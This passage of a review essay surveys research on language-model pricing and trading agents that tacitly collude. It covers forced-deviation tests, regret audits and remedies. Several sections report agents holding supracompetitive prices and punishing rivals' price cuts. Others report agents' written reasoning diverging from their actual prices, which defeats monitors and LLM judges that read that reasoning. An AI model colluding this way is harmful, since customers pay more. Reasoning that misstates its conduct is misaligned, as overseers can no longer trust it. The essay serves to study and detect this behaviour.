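Tran and Yu calculate this baseline for each market they test. For most of their pricing agents it lies between about 0.3 and 0.4, depending on the prices and the size of the cut. A response counts as evidence of punishment only if it exceeds the baseline.

Recorded prices can also hide collusion. If two sellers hold the same high price in every period because each knows the other would retaliate against a price cut, neither price ever moves, so a regression on those prices cannot detect the threat.

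### A forced cut in a copied market

The central test is a version of the forced deviation test that Calvano and colleagues used on Q-learning programs in 2020. Language models complicate it because they choose their words partly at random, so a rival's price that falls after a forced price cut might have fallen anyway.

Tran and Yu deal with this by copying the whole market partway through a run, including the price history and the agents' notes to themselves. Both copies use the same sampling seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices, so an agent should give the same answer in both as long as it receives the same text. In one copy, the program then overrides one agent's decision for a single period, setting either the agent's best response or a price 10 percent lower than the one it was charging. After that, all agents decide for themselves in both copies for another four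 to eight periods.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the program makes one of them charge 1.63. In the following period, the rival charges 1.63 in the copy with the cut and 1.81 in the unaltered copy. The 18-cent cut lowered the rival's price by 18 cents, so the response is 1, well above the baseline of 0.43.

The test also measures whether cutting the price was profitable. The table gives the price-cutting seller's profit relative to the unaltered market. The calculation assumes that this seller returns its price to 1.81 after one period, its rival reacts for one period, and the discount factor is 0.95.

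| Rival's reply | Rival's price in the next period | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the cut | 1.81 | +3.9 |
| Follows as a best responder would | 1.73 | 0.0 |
| Matches the cut | 1.63 | −5.4 |

The cut roughly breaks even against a rival that does not punish price cuts. Real agents' later prices also vary, which makes it hard to tell a gain of zero from a small loss. Tran and Yu therefore judge GPT-5.2 by the size of the response.

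The method depends on the two copies of a market being alike. To check this, the researchers also copied markets without forcing a price cut. When they ran an open model on their own machines, the answers in the two copies agreed in 94 to 98 percent of cases. When they used a model through OpenAI's service, which does not guarantee that the same seed gives the same answer, only 23 to 45 percent agreed. This makes the results for OpenAI's models noisier but should not bias them.

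Tests can also compare the ordinary agent with placebos, which are agents that cannot collude. Some placebos trade alone, and others are told that only the current period's profit counts. Punishing a rival costs money now and pays off later, so an agent with those instructions has no reason to do it. If it behaves like the ordinary agent anyway, the ordinary agent's behavior is not evidence of collusion.

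Tran and Yu checked that the test could detect punishment by trying it on agents that they knew would punish. They told Qwen3-8B to hold the monopoly price and to answer a cut by charging the Nash price for one period. When one agent was forced to cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66, its rival's price fell from 1.92 to 1.47, and the measured response was 1.72, as it should have been. Q-learning programs had a response of 1.30. But the test failed to detect punishment when agents told to punish in the trading market could see only the total of all orders. Random orders by other traders kept setting off the punishment, and the response to a real deviation was too small to measure. A negative result is therefore only weak evidence that agents don't punish when rivals' actions are hidden.

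### Prompted models when a rival undercuts them

Of the nine prompted models that set prices, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. Among the others, only Qwen3-32B lowered its price by more than the baseline after a rival was forced to play its best response. Its placebo did the same, so concern for future profit cannot explain the reaction. OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b settled near the Nash price, and after a 10 percent cut they lowered their prices no more than a best responder would.

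GPT-5.2 was tested at high reasoning effort with the instructions of Fish and colleagues, which gave it a long-run goal. It matched a 10 percent price cut in full, with a response of 1.01 compared with a best-response baseline of 0.37. With the placebo, which gave it no long-run goal, its response was 0.45, only slightly above the baseline.

Tran and Yu returned to the two sessions, out of eight, that had reached cartel-like prices. They forced six more price cuts in each, and the rival matched every one. They then restored one of the two sessions with the same prices and written plans, but changed the goal to current profit. The response fell to 0.40, about that of a best responder. The plans still contained a rule to match cuts, but GPT-5.2 followed it only when its goal included future profit. This is the strongest evidence so far that a language model can sustain a high price by punishing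 price cuts, although the restored session had only four forced cuts.

Another session shows why the punishment test is not enough on its own. Both sellers settled at about 2.56, far above the monopoly price, and each earned only 0.61 times the Nash profit, less than they would have earned by competing. Their plans still included matching price cuts. Evidence of collusion therefore has to include both a high price that is more profitable than competition and a reaction that protects it.

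### Two trained sellers with the same profits

Prompted models come to the market with whatever habits their developers' training gave them. To see how punishment might arise, Tran and Yu trained small models in the pricing market by reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely if they led to more profit. They varied the rival that the model faced during training:

- A copy of the model itself.
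- A tit-for-tat rival, which charges whatever the model charged in the previous period.
- A cheating rival, which charges the monopoly price but cuts it by 10 to 25 percent in about half the periods. Only a price war stops it, and then for ten periods. The model has to answer a cut with a price at least 0.10 below both the cut and the Nash price.

Afterwards they paired each trained model with a copy of itself, as if two competing firms had bought the same software. These are the results of the first training run with each rival, for Qwen3-0.6B:

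| Rival in training | Price with a copy | Profit, in multiples of Nash | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut, in Nash profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Cheating rival | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

Price and profit do not distinguish the model trained against tit-for-tat from the one trained against the cheating rival. Yet a newcomer could undercut the tit-for-tat-trained model without being punished. That model had learned that its own cuts were unprofitable, because its training rival always matched them. But a tit-for-tat rival never cuts first, so the model had never had to respond to a cut. The other model had plenty of practice responding to the cheating rival's cuts, and learned to copy its rival's last price. When Tran and Yu put the two trained models in one market, both charged 2.00,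 and the forced cuts correctly identified the one that punished.

The punishment was weak. If both sellers charge 2.00, a seller that cuts its price to 1.80 earns an extra 8.8, then loses 9.7 one period later when its rival copies the cut. If nothing else happens, the cut is unprofitable only when the discount factor is above 0.91, whereas a grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price at discount factors above about 0.39. Since 2.00 is above the monopoly price, small cuts were profitable even when the rival matched them.

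It was also unreliable. Tran and Yu repeated the training against the cheating rival nine times. In seven of the nine runs, the copies held a high price. In four of those seven, a seller that cut its price by 10 percent lost money, though twice only narrowly. In the other three, the copies took turns charging the lower price, one period each, and the seller that cut first came out ahead. With only nine runs, the true share in which the copies learn to punish a cut could be anywhere from 14 to 79 percent. In the remaining two runs, the copies ended up at low prices. One of these two low-price models had behaved like the others throughout training, so its developer would have had no warning.

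None of the models learned the price war without help, although it would have earned more than copying. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model tries, and in each of the nine runs the model tried a war between 5 and 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a price cut. Q-learning programs, which try every price, learned the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but with thirty times as much experience. When the researchers forced a war in one out of ten responses, the language model learned it in all four runs. In three of those runs, it used the price war mostly in situations similar to those where the researchers had forced it, such as after a cut from the monopoly price.

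### Traders who ignore the depth of the market

Changing the unit of measurement reveals even more in the Kyle market, where informed traders collude by holding back their orders. The unit there is market depth, $s$, which measures the amount of random trading alongside the informed traders. If depth doubles, an order moves the price half as much, so traders should order twice as much. Their position on the scale from competition (0) to the cartel (1) should stay the same.

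If two traders instead always order $b$ units for each unit of the share's value, whatever the depth, the index becomes

$$\Delta = 4\left(1 - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,b}{s}\right)$$

The same habit then looks like reckless competition in a shallow market and like a cartel in a deep one. Tran and Yu observed this pattern in most models that answered without reasoning first:

| Traders | $s = 0.5$ | $s = 1$ | $s = 2$ |
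|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule with $b = 1$ | −7.3 | −1.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.1 | −1.2 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B | −2.0 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 0.0 | not tested | 0.0 |

A researcher who tested Mistral-7B only at a depth of 1 would have found almost exactly the cartel outcome. Its traders lost money, though, so checking profits would have raised doubts about collusion. That check would not have helped with a Qwen3-0.6B model that was trained against copies of itself and learned to order exactly the share's value. At a depth of 2, it earned 1.15 times the Nash profit, about as much as a cartel earns. But it ordered the same amount when it traded alone, and its rival did not react to a forced deviation.

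Adding traders revealed another rule: GPT-5.4-nano with reasoning ordered about half as much with rivals as it did alone, whether it had one rival or two. It ordered 1.88 units per unit of value when alone, 0.92 with one rival and 0.91 with two. A cartel of three would have cut back further, to 0.77 each, so the model's orders don't match collusion even though halving an order when a rival is present looks collusive.

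The tests found no prompted trader that punished a rival for deviating. None of the 24 tests in which traders could see each other's orders found a significant response. Across all 140 tests, two did, fewer than the roughly three expected by chance. Q-learning traders came close to the cartel outcome, but when one deviated, its rivals did not react and it profited. This supports Dou, Goldstein and Ji's proposal that a learning bias explains cautious trading. When there was little noise, the Q-learning rivals did respond, as in that earlier work, but too weakly to make deviating unprofitable.

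### What a one-period cut can miss

Tran and Yu warn against reading their results as proof that language models cannot collude. They forced deviations lasting only one period, so an agent that tolerates a single cut but punishes repeated ones could appear harmless. GPT-5.2 was the only commercial model whose pricing they audited, and they tested no leading models from other companies. The models they trained had at most four billion parameters. They also chose the two cartel-like sessions for further testing after seeing the results. The average response of 1.01 is better supported. Even if each of the eight sessions counts as a single observation, the true average is very likely above 0.77, which is twice the baseline.

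The method also requires the auditor to copy the market. They can't rerun a real marketplace with one price changed, so they would have to rebuild it in a simulation or compare similar markets, with less precise results.

Economists have argued for years about whether a price that falls after a cut and then recovers is a sign of punishment or only looks like one. They have argued this using the Q-learning programs that Tran and Yu treat as known punishers.

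### The dispute over Q-learning programs

Calvano and co-authors defended their reading in a 2023 paper that separates genuine from spurious collusion. Collusion is spurious if high prices result only from how the programs learn, for instance from overly optimistic starting values. Calvano and co-authors classed their 2020 results as genuine because the programs reacted to price cuts and colluded less when future profit mattered less. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists a cause of spurious collusion besides those already mentioned, such as too little exploration. This cause is the programs' tendency to charge the same price as each other.

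Epivent and Lambin challenged the first of these reasons in 2024. In the same market, they forced one program to raise its price, and a price war followed, as it did after a cut. A seller that wants to deter undercutting has no obvious reason to punish a rival for raising its price. Epivent and Lambin accept that an equilibrium strategy may punish every departure from the agreed price, including a rise, but they know of no human cartel that works like this. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in their Q-learning programs, which lowered their price by 1.27 per unit after a cut and by 1.26 per unit after a rise.

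Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) object to the logic of the test. They constructed strategies that are neither an equilibrium nor a scheme of rewards and punishments, but still produce the whole pattern in which the rival cuts its price, prices recover and the deviation is unprofitable. To rule out such strategies, a researcher would have to check every possible deviation. Den Boer et al. did this for a market with two possible prices, but with 15 there are too many combinations.

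Lopes de Moraes and De Losso got around part of that problem in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), which is also the source for this account of the dispute. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the market of the 2020 study and then switched off learning. As in that study, the rival lowered its price after a forced cut, in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their old pattern, in 1,006. But in 914 pairs, the programs would have returned to the same pattern from any of the 225 possible combinations of prices, so their recovery gives no information about what caused the disturbance.

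They also calculated the most profitable sequence of prices against each program, which one can work out exactly from the program's table once learning is off. The one-period price cut used in the standard test lost money in 92 percent of pairs, but the best sequence earned 17.5 percent more on average than not deviating. The programs were therefore still open to deviations that neither had tried.

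Finally, they paired programs from different training runs, as Calvano and colleagues had done, but did not let the programs learn again. The price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

The 17.5 percent is hard to reconcile with the 2020 study, in which neither program could gain by changing its strategy in about half of the sessions and the average shortfall was 0.2 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not dispute those figures. They describe them as losses from a single step, while their own calculation lets the deviating program plan ahead. They also stopped training after two million periods, while Calvano and colleagues waited until the strategies were stable. So the critics have shown that a fall and recovery in price is not enough to identify punishment, but they have not given another explanation for the finding that the programs priced almost competitively without memory or concern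 for the future.

The evidence on GPT-5.2 avoids some of this criticism, because its response shrank to the baseline when Tran and Yu changed its goal but left prices and plans the same. They also checked the recorded prices for a specific reaction to cuts, and found that its sellers followed cuts by 0.44 per unit and rises by 0.18, but with eight sessions this difference could be chance. The finding that GPT-5.2 matches price cuts is well supported, but they did not search for the best deviation against it, so we don't know whether a cleverer rival could still exploit it.

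### Testing for regret instead

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test that needs neither a copied market nor a view on punishment. It uses regret, the extra profit that a seller would have made by charging other prices while its rivals' prices stayed as they were. The version they use, calibrated regret, considers every way of replacing each price that the seller charged with another:

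$$R = \max_{\sigma}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[u_t\big(\sigma(p_t)\big) - u_t(p_t)\Big]$$

Here $p_t$ is the seller's price in period $t$, $u_t(p)$ is the profit it would have made at price $p$, and $\sigma$ is the replacement rule, such as "whenever you charged 1.92, charge 1.66 instead".

If both sellers in the standard market charge 1.92 for 100 periods, each earns 33.75 per period. Either seller could have earned 41.2 by charging 1.66 against the same rival prices, so each has a regret of about 7.4 per period and fails the test. If both charge 1.47, neither could have earned more at another price, so each has zero regret and passes.

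A simpler, more lenient version compares the seller only with the best single price for the whole record. Suppose both sellers charge 1.92 in half of the periods and 1.47 in the other half. A seller would have earned 2.8 more per period by always charging the best single price, about 1.58, and 3.7 more by replacing only the 1.92 and keeping the 1.47. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) show in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that a rival can manipulate a program into charging supracompetitive prices if the program has low regret only in the lenient sense.

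The auditor needs the seller's own prices and sales, plus the probability with which the program chose each price. The auditor uses these probabilities to estimate how much the seller would have sold at other prices. If a program charges 1.66 with a probability of 2 percent and sells 62 units when it does, the auditor enters 62/0.02 = 3,100 for that period and zero for every period with a different price. Over a long record, the average of these entries approaches the true sales per period at 1.66. The program must therefore occasionally try other prices, which Hartline and colleagues say it can do at little cost. If a language model returns only one price per period, the program around it would need to add this random variation.

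The auditor does not need to know the rivals' costs or strategies, or see anyone's source code. A seller can pass the test regardless of what its competitors do, and it is allowed to react to public information. For example, a hotel may charge more on weekdays because demand is commonly known to be higher then.

The auditor also does not know the seller's cost. A price of 1.92 is collusive for a seller with a unit cost of 1, but it would be the best response to a rival charging 1.92 if the seller's unit cost were 1.53. A program can therefore charge the monopoly price and pass the test by behaving as if its cost were 1.53. Hartline and colleagues accept this limitation because a regulator cannot know what a seller is thinking. They suggest that platforms could require sellers to enter their costs and then check prices against those costs.

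Regret also cannot distinguish the two trained sellers that charged 2.00. Each would have earned about 10 more per period at 1.69, so both fail by the same amount, though only one of them punishes price cuts. The calculation holds rivals' prices fixed, so it ignores any retaliation a cut would have provoked. A seller can therefore fail because it keeps its price high to avoid punishment or because it has misjudged demand. According to Tran and Yu, Nakamura and co-authors (2026) also use regret to audit collusion, but among AI agents that are supposed to cooperate.

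### High prices without threats

Customers pay the same high price whether it rests on a threat or on a mistake. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to worry about high prices even when sellers make neither threats nor mistakes. In its model, two sellers choose their pricing algorithms one after the other. The first picks any learning algorithm whose regret shrinks towards zero. The second then picks any pricing policy that earns at least as much as random prices would, even one that never reacts to the first seller. Prices still end up above the competitive level. Some pairs of strategies without threats lead to near-monopoly prices, and neither seller can do better by switching to a different algorithm.

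A small calculation in the standard market illustrates how this is possible. Suppose one seller fixes its price at 1.64. Its rival's best response is about 1.55. The first seller then earns 23.7 and the rival 29.5, both above the Nash profit of 22.3. The fixed price cannot punish the rival, because it does not react to anything. It raises both profits because the rival has less reason to charge a low price when its competitor's price is high. This arrangement raises prices only about a quarter of the way from the Nash to the monopoly level, so the theoretical result is considerably stronger.

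A forced deviation test would find no punishment in this market. The rival would pass a regret audit because it is doing the best it can, and only the seller with the fixed price would fail. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to include strategies without threats. *Online Optimization Algorithms* already uses the term for any supracompetitive outcome, though it notes that other recent work warns against equating such outcomes with collusion.

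The cause of high prices still matters to anyone who wants to lower them. Correcting a model's estimate of demand would help a seller that overcharges by mistake, but it might also help a colluding pair collude more profitably. The two GPT-5.2 sellers that charged 2.56 would have earned more at 1.92, and they could already respond to a price cut.

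## Can instructions, training or reading the agents' reasoning keep prices competitive?

The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude, but whether this works depends on the model. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer, Tosato and colleagues (2026) tested this instruction on two models in the standard market. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lowered their prices to the Nash price, while agents built on a small DeepSeek model raised theirs almost to the monopoly price.

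### An instruction not to collude

The DeepSeek model has seven billion parameters and reasons in writing before it answers, so Riemer and colleagues left out the files for plans and insights that earlier agents had used. The basic instruction was to maximise long-run profit. One variant added that it was "imperative" to avoid "both intentional and tacit collusion". Two longer variants kept that addition and included more text, one a description of cartels from Wikipedia and the other a warning that fines could be catastrophic for the business. The researchers ran each variant 20 times for 300 periods and averaged the results over the whole run. They drew the sellers' first prices at random from within five cents of the Nash price, so any higher price had to develop during the run.

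| Instruction | DeepSeek: price | DeepSeek: profit index | GPT-5.4: price | GPT-5.4: profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.67 | 0.44 | 1.55 | 0.20 |
| Same, and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 | 1.47 | 0.00 |
| Same, with a description of cartels | 2.07 | 0.01 | 1.47 | 0.00 |
| Same, with a warning about penalties | 1.96 | 0.21 | 1.47 | 0.00 |
| Maximise profit by colluding | 1.78 | 0.61 | not reported | not reported |

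The instruction to avoid collusion left both the customers and the DeepSeek sellers worse off. The sellers' average price rose by 23 cents. The rise is unlikely to be chance, although with 20 runs its true size could be anywhere from about 4 to 42 cents. Out of 100 customers, 30 bought nothing, compared with 13 under the basic instruction. The sellers' profit index fell from 0.44 to 0.19, so the instruction would seem to have worked if judged by profit alone. Each seller earned 24.4, compared with the 33.7 that a steady price of 1.90 would bring, which suggests that prices were uneven, as in the GPT-5.2 runs.

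Riemer and colleagues attribute this to "context rot", in which a model performs worse as its instructions get longer. But the model was already poor at pricing. In a market without competitors, it earned 72 percent of the maximum profit when its goal was to maximise profit, and 88 percent when its goal was to maximise demand. GPT-4 had earned 99 percent in a similar test. When the researchers replaced words like "price" and "profit" with letters, the two DeepSeek sellers charged 2.83 on average, although the market was the same. Results from a model that depends this much on wording can't show whether a competent seller would follow an instruction to compete.

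The GPT-5.4 result is more informative, and it contradicts the paper's main claim, stated in its abstract, that tacit collusion "persists even when humans prompt the agents not to collude". That is true of the DeepSeek model but not of GPT-5.4, whose results appear in an appendix. Riemer and colleagues also leave those results out of a short summary of their work.

It is still unclear how GPT-5.4 reached the Nash price. Every run started at about 1.47, so an agent could follow the instruction by keeping its first price. Such an agent might not lower a price that was already too high. Starting some runs at 1.92 would show whether the agents compete or keep their starting price.

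Both sellers also had the same instruction. In a real market, one merchant might include it and a competitor might not, and both have a reason to leave it out, since the GPT-5.4 agents earned about 10 percent more than the competitive profit without it. The instruction that Keppo and colleagues used to bring prices down to the Nash level has the same problem, because it told agents to ignore future profit altogether, and few merchants would want that.

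The language of the instructions may matter too. Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, compared English and Portuguese. Both authors work at Brazil's competition authority, CADE. Their sellers ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash or on Sabiá-3, from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI, which specialises in models for Brazil. Each seller's sales fell by 200 units when it raised its own price by 1, and rose by 100 units when its rival did:

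$$q_i = 1400 - 200\,p_i + 100\,p_j$$

With a unit cost of 2, the Nash price is 6 and the monopoly price is 8. High prices are less rewarding here than in the standard market, since a seller earns 3,600 at the monopoly price, only 12.5 percent more than the 3,200 it earns at the Nash price. Prices still settled above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. The outcomes also differed between the two languages, so a company that has tested a safeguard in English can't assume that a translation will work equally well, although Neves and Bussmann were not testing safeguards themselves.

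### Telling the agents that someone is watching

Riemer and colleagues also told the DeepSeek agents that the government was monitoring them for collusion. The average price was 1.67 without this notice, 1.62 when the agents were told that their behaviour was being monitored, 1.72 when they were told that their thoughts were, and 1.57 when they were told that both were. Only the drop to 1.57 is probably more than chance.

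A notice telling the agents that the government was monitoring their thoughts backfired when their instructions also hinted that they should cooperate with their competitor. It raised the profit index from 0.32 to 0.62.

Garra tested a warning about monitoring on DeepSeek-V3.1, along with two remedies that changed the market itself. The first was a penalty that the agents didn't know about, and the second was an extra seller that set its price at random. Each remedy had seven runs with each of the GPT-4 experiment's two wordings, P1 and P2:

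| Remedy | Nash price | Price with P1 | P1 runs above Nash | Price with P2 | P2 runs above Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.47 | 1.73 | 7 of 7 | 1.40 | 2 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.47 | 1.58 | 6 | 1.45 | 4 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.47 | 1.51 | 3 | 1.43 | 2 |
| Random third seller | 1.38 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.29 | 0 |

With P1, the warning moved prices more than halfway from their original level to the Nash price, but prices in six of the seven runs stayed above the Nash price. With P2, prices had been below the Nash price, and the warning raised them slightly.

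Garra reports that the price difference between P1 and P2 was no longer statistically significant once the agents had the warning. This doesn't establish that the warning lowered prices, because the test compares the two wordings, not prices with and without the warning, and a rise in P2 prices closed about a quarter of the gap. With only seven runs per group, a real difference can also easily fail to reach significance.

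### Making high prices less profitable

Garra's hidden penalty reduces the profit that an agent sees after each period:

$$\tilde{\pi}_{i,t} = \pi_{i,t} - \phi_t\,X_{i,t}$$

Here $\pi_{i,t}$ is what seller $i$ actually earned in period $t$, and $X_{i,t}$ is its accumulated overcharge, which grows as long as it keeps its price above the Nash price. $\phi_t$ is the probability that an authority detects the overcharge, and it depends on the average market price. The agents never see this formula. Garra searched their plans for words like "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. They probably lowered their prices because high prices had become less profitable.

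With P1, the average price fell to within four cents of the Nash price, the best result among the remedies that left the number of sellers unchanged. The number of runs above the Nash price fell from seven to three, but a difference of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.07). By the last 50 periods, the penalty was taking less than 5 percent of these sellers' profits.

Fines worked less well for Riemer and colleagues. They had the small DeepSeek model act as a "Warden" that set fines based on the sellers' prices and profits. With two sellers, the average price barely changed, from 1.67 to 1.64. With three, it rose from 1.55 to 1.63, although this may be chance.

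The Warden's fines took 3 to 4 percent of profits, not much less than Garra's penalty, so their average size doesn't explain the difference. It matters more whether a seller can reduce its fine by lowering its price, which Garra's formula ensures. The Warden set fines by its own judgment and was instructed to keep them as small as possible, so the link between price and fine may have been weak.

This fits a 2005 model of cartels by Joseph Harrington, which inspired Garra's penalty. In that model, damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price a cartel eventually charges, but a fixed fine has no effect on it because the fine is the same however large the overcharge. The two experiments are hard to compare directly because they used different language models. Riemer and colleagues add that Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors achieved larger improvements when sellers chose quantities, although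 profits also stayed above competitive levels there.

The main obstacle to using a penalty like Garra's is that the regulator has to know the competitive price. Garra could calculate it from the demand formula, but a real regulator would have to estimate it. An estimate that was too low would penalize sellers for charging competitive prices, and one that was too high would leave some overcharging unpenalized.

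The random third seller avoids this problem in principle, because it doesn't need to identify overcharging. In Garra's version, it drew a new price around 1.47 in every period, regardless of what the others did. Both agents then charged less than 1.38, the Nash price for a market with such a seller. Ordinary competition from an extra seller explains part of the drop in prices, but with P1, prices fell by 40 cents while the Nash price fell by only nine. The random prices may also have disrupted how the two agents followed each other, but the experiment can't separate these effects.

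Someone would have to run this third business. Garra also doubts that regulators should aim for prices below the Nash level. If sellers earn less than they would under normal competition, some may leave the market.

Neither study forced an agent to cut its price while a remedy was in place, so the agents may have charged less but remained just as ready to punish a rival's price cut. If so, prices could rise again once the warning or penalty was removed.

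### When a model rewrites the instructions

All these instructions came from people. Companies increasingly let a language model improve an agent's instructions, based on how well the agent has done so far. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, applied this to a market with two sellers. Besides their ordinary instructions, both sellers received the same piece of strategic guidance, which was empty at the start. A loop then filled it in:

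1. The two agents set prices in several markets and noted their reasons.
2. Another model read the current guidance and the complete records of both sellers.
3. That model rewrote the guidance, and the agents used the new version in the next round.

The rewriting model had to give general advice rather than prices for particular markets, and Tian forbade it from using this advice to pass secret information between sellers.

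After three rounds, prices were steadier and the two sellers' profits were more equal. Their total profit had not changed significantly, but each seller's profit was closer than at the start to what it would have made under a monopoly (p = 0.03). The guidance was to keep a stable discount relative to the rival, avoid charging exactly the same price, and find the market's limits. Agents with this guidance behaved similarly in new markets with different demand, so the loop had not just found prices that suited the original markets.

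Tian describes this as more stable collusion. The sellers did not earn more in total, so it is not clear that customers were worse off. Steadier prices could still matter in the long run, because a seller that earns as much as its partner has less reason to stop colluding. But the main evidence for the change is a single p-value of 0.03, from an experiment that measured profits after each of several rounds.

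The design also made coordination easy. Both sellers followed the same guidance, and its author could see both sellers' private records. This resembles two competitors hiring the same consultant more than two firms making their own decisions. A test would be closer to most real markets if a model refined only one seller's guidance and the rival used its own.

The loop is a problem for any remedy that relies on instructions. Even if a merchant starts with wording that keeps prices competitive, a few rounds of automatic rewriting to raise profit could remove its effect. The same method might also find wording that keeps prices low if the rewriting model were given that goal, but Tian did not try this.

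### Changing the model itself

Training a model to price competitively would be harder for a merchant to undo than an instruction. But training can push prices in either direction. The small models that Tran and Yu trained ended up near the Nash price or above the monopoly price, depending on which rival they had faced in training.

Riemer and colleagues altered the small DeepSeek model directly, which lowered its average price to 1.49 and its profit index to 0.01. They had failed to do this by instructing the same model not to collude. The change also affected prices in markets with three sellers, but less strongly when only some sellers used the altered model.

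These results come from small models in one kind of market, so they don't show whether a leading commercial model could learn to price competitively across many products, or whether it would still do so after its developer's next update.

### Comparing what agents write with what they do

An authority or a merchant could read the agents' reasoning instead of changing the agents, and step in when the reasoning looks collusive. This would be useful only if what the agents write is related to the prices they set, and the evidence on that is mixed. Sentences that Fish and colleagues implanted in GPT-4's notes changed its prices, but in Tran and Yu's experiment GPT-5.2 kept writing that it would match price cuts after it had stopped matching them.

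Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, studied this question with nine models in the standard market, in runs of 300 periods. The agents saw the latest prices and their own total profit so far, and had to reason step by step before choosing a price. Lee and Park then drew two graphs for each run, with arrows from causes to effects.

The first graph shows what the agent claims. A separate language model reads the reasoning and lists every statement about cause and effect. For example, if an agent writes that it will lose customers when its competitor cuts prices, the graph gets an arrow from the competitor's price to the agent's sales. An arrow stays in the graph if the claim appears in at least five of the 300 periods. Lee and Park checked 40 samples of reasoning by hand and found that 87 percent of the claims the model listed were correct.

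The second graph comes from the recorded numbers. It relies mainly on Granger causality, a statistical test of whether one series helps to predict another. If an agent's price is easier to predict from its own past prices *and* its competitor's than from its own alone, the graph gets an arrow from the competitor's price to the agent's. To compare the graphs, Lee and Park kept four variables (the agent's own price, sales and profit, and its competitor's price) and calculated

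$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{links that appear in both graphs}}{\text{links that appear in at least one graph}}$$

They also calculated how often the shared links point in the same direction. The table gives the results for five of the nine models:

| Model | Profit index, two sellers | Profit index, three sellers | Overlap | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
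| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

GPT-5's claims matched the recorded data better than those of any other model, yet its agents earned more than the competitive profit with both two and three sellers. An inspector looking for mismatches between agents' explanations and behaviour would have had little reason to look at GPT-5. Across all nine models, there was no significant relationship between accurate reasoning and high profits (p = 0.43), although nine models are too few to rule out a relationship.

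The profit indices for two sellers are probably too high. Lee and Park give the competitive and monopoly profits as 0.183 and 0.316 per customer, but the demand formula yields 0.223 and 0.338. They also report an index of 1.04 for Sonnet under one instruction, and an index above 1 would be impossible with the correct benchmarks. If the published indices were calculated from the wrong values, GPT-5's is about 0.30 instead of 0.56, and Sonnet's is about 0.79 instead of 0.98. Both models still earned more than they would have under competition.

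The method is limited because some links hold whether a seller is competing or colluding. In both cases, a higher price reduces sales, and sales affect profit. An agent that describes these links correctly gets a good score without revealing why it doesn't undercut its rival. The model that read the reasoning also looked for mentions of long-term cooperation and the risk of a price war, which are much closer to what an inspector would want to know. But nothing in the recorded numbers corresponds to them, so Lee and Park left them out of the comparison.

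Lee and Park also tested more directly whether the agents' reasoning reveals their intentions. They labelled each period's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral according to its wording, then gave each price one of the same labels depending on whether it was below, above or close to the rival's previous price. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference between the two sets of labels was 0.03 for Haiku, 0.10 for Sonnet, 0.23 for GPT-5 and up to 0.46 for the other models. The measure is crude, since two sellers who match each other at the monopoly price count as neutral. Still, Lee and Park conclude that a regulator could have recognised coordination by the Claude agents from their reasoning alone.

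That conclusion is in tension with the claim in the paper's subtitle that monitoring the reasoning "cannot detect" collusion. Lee and Park did not measure how often a reader would catch colluding agents or wrongly accuse competitive ones. Their results support the weaker claim that reading the reasoning shouldn't be the only safeguard, because an agent can describe its market accurately and still keep prices high.

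### Asking another model to spot collusion

Riemer and colleagues gave the DeepSeek agents' reasoning to another copy of the same model and had it rate the likelihood of collusion from 1 to 10. The average was 3.4 for agents given the basic instruction to maximise profit and 6.4 for agents told to collude. The second group may have scored higher simply because their reasoning repeated the instruction.

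The judge did much worse when the researchers changed the agents' behaviour without changing their instructions. Prices then ranged from almost competitive to most of the way to monopoly, but the judge's assessments hardly changed. Riemer and colleagues repeated the test with a panel of seven models as judges, and none tracked the change.

Because the change in behaviour was artificial, this experiment shows that agents' prices can differ from what their reasoning suggests, but not how often this happens in ordinary agents. High prices that develop during a run might leave clearer traces in the text. The judges also saw only the reasoning, whereas an inspector would normally have the prices too and could use the text to help explain any that looked suspicious. Riemer and colleagues nevertheless consider the reasoning too unreliable to serve as evidence, and argue that agents should have to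 pass a test of their behaviour before they set prices in real markets.

Another approach is to supervise agents while they set prices and correct them, but Anto and Vazquez (2026) find that the best form of intervention differs between models. A supervisor that works well with one model would therefore need retesting whenever a merchant switched models.

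## Do simulated markets predict what happens in real ones?

The field evidence on automated pricing comes from petrol stations and online sellers whose software was not a language model. Companies that use generative AI for pricing mostly use it quite differently from how the experiments do. A forecast based on the simulated markets therefore has to allow for different software as well as the greater complexity of real markets.

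### Where generative AI advises on prices

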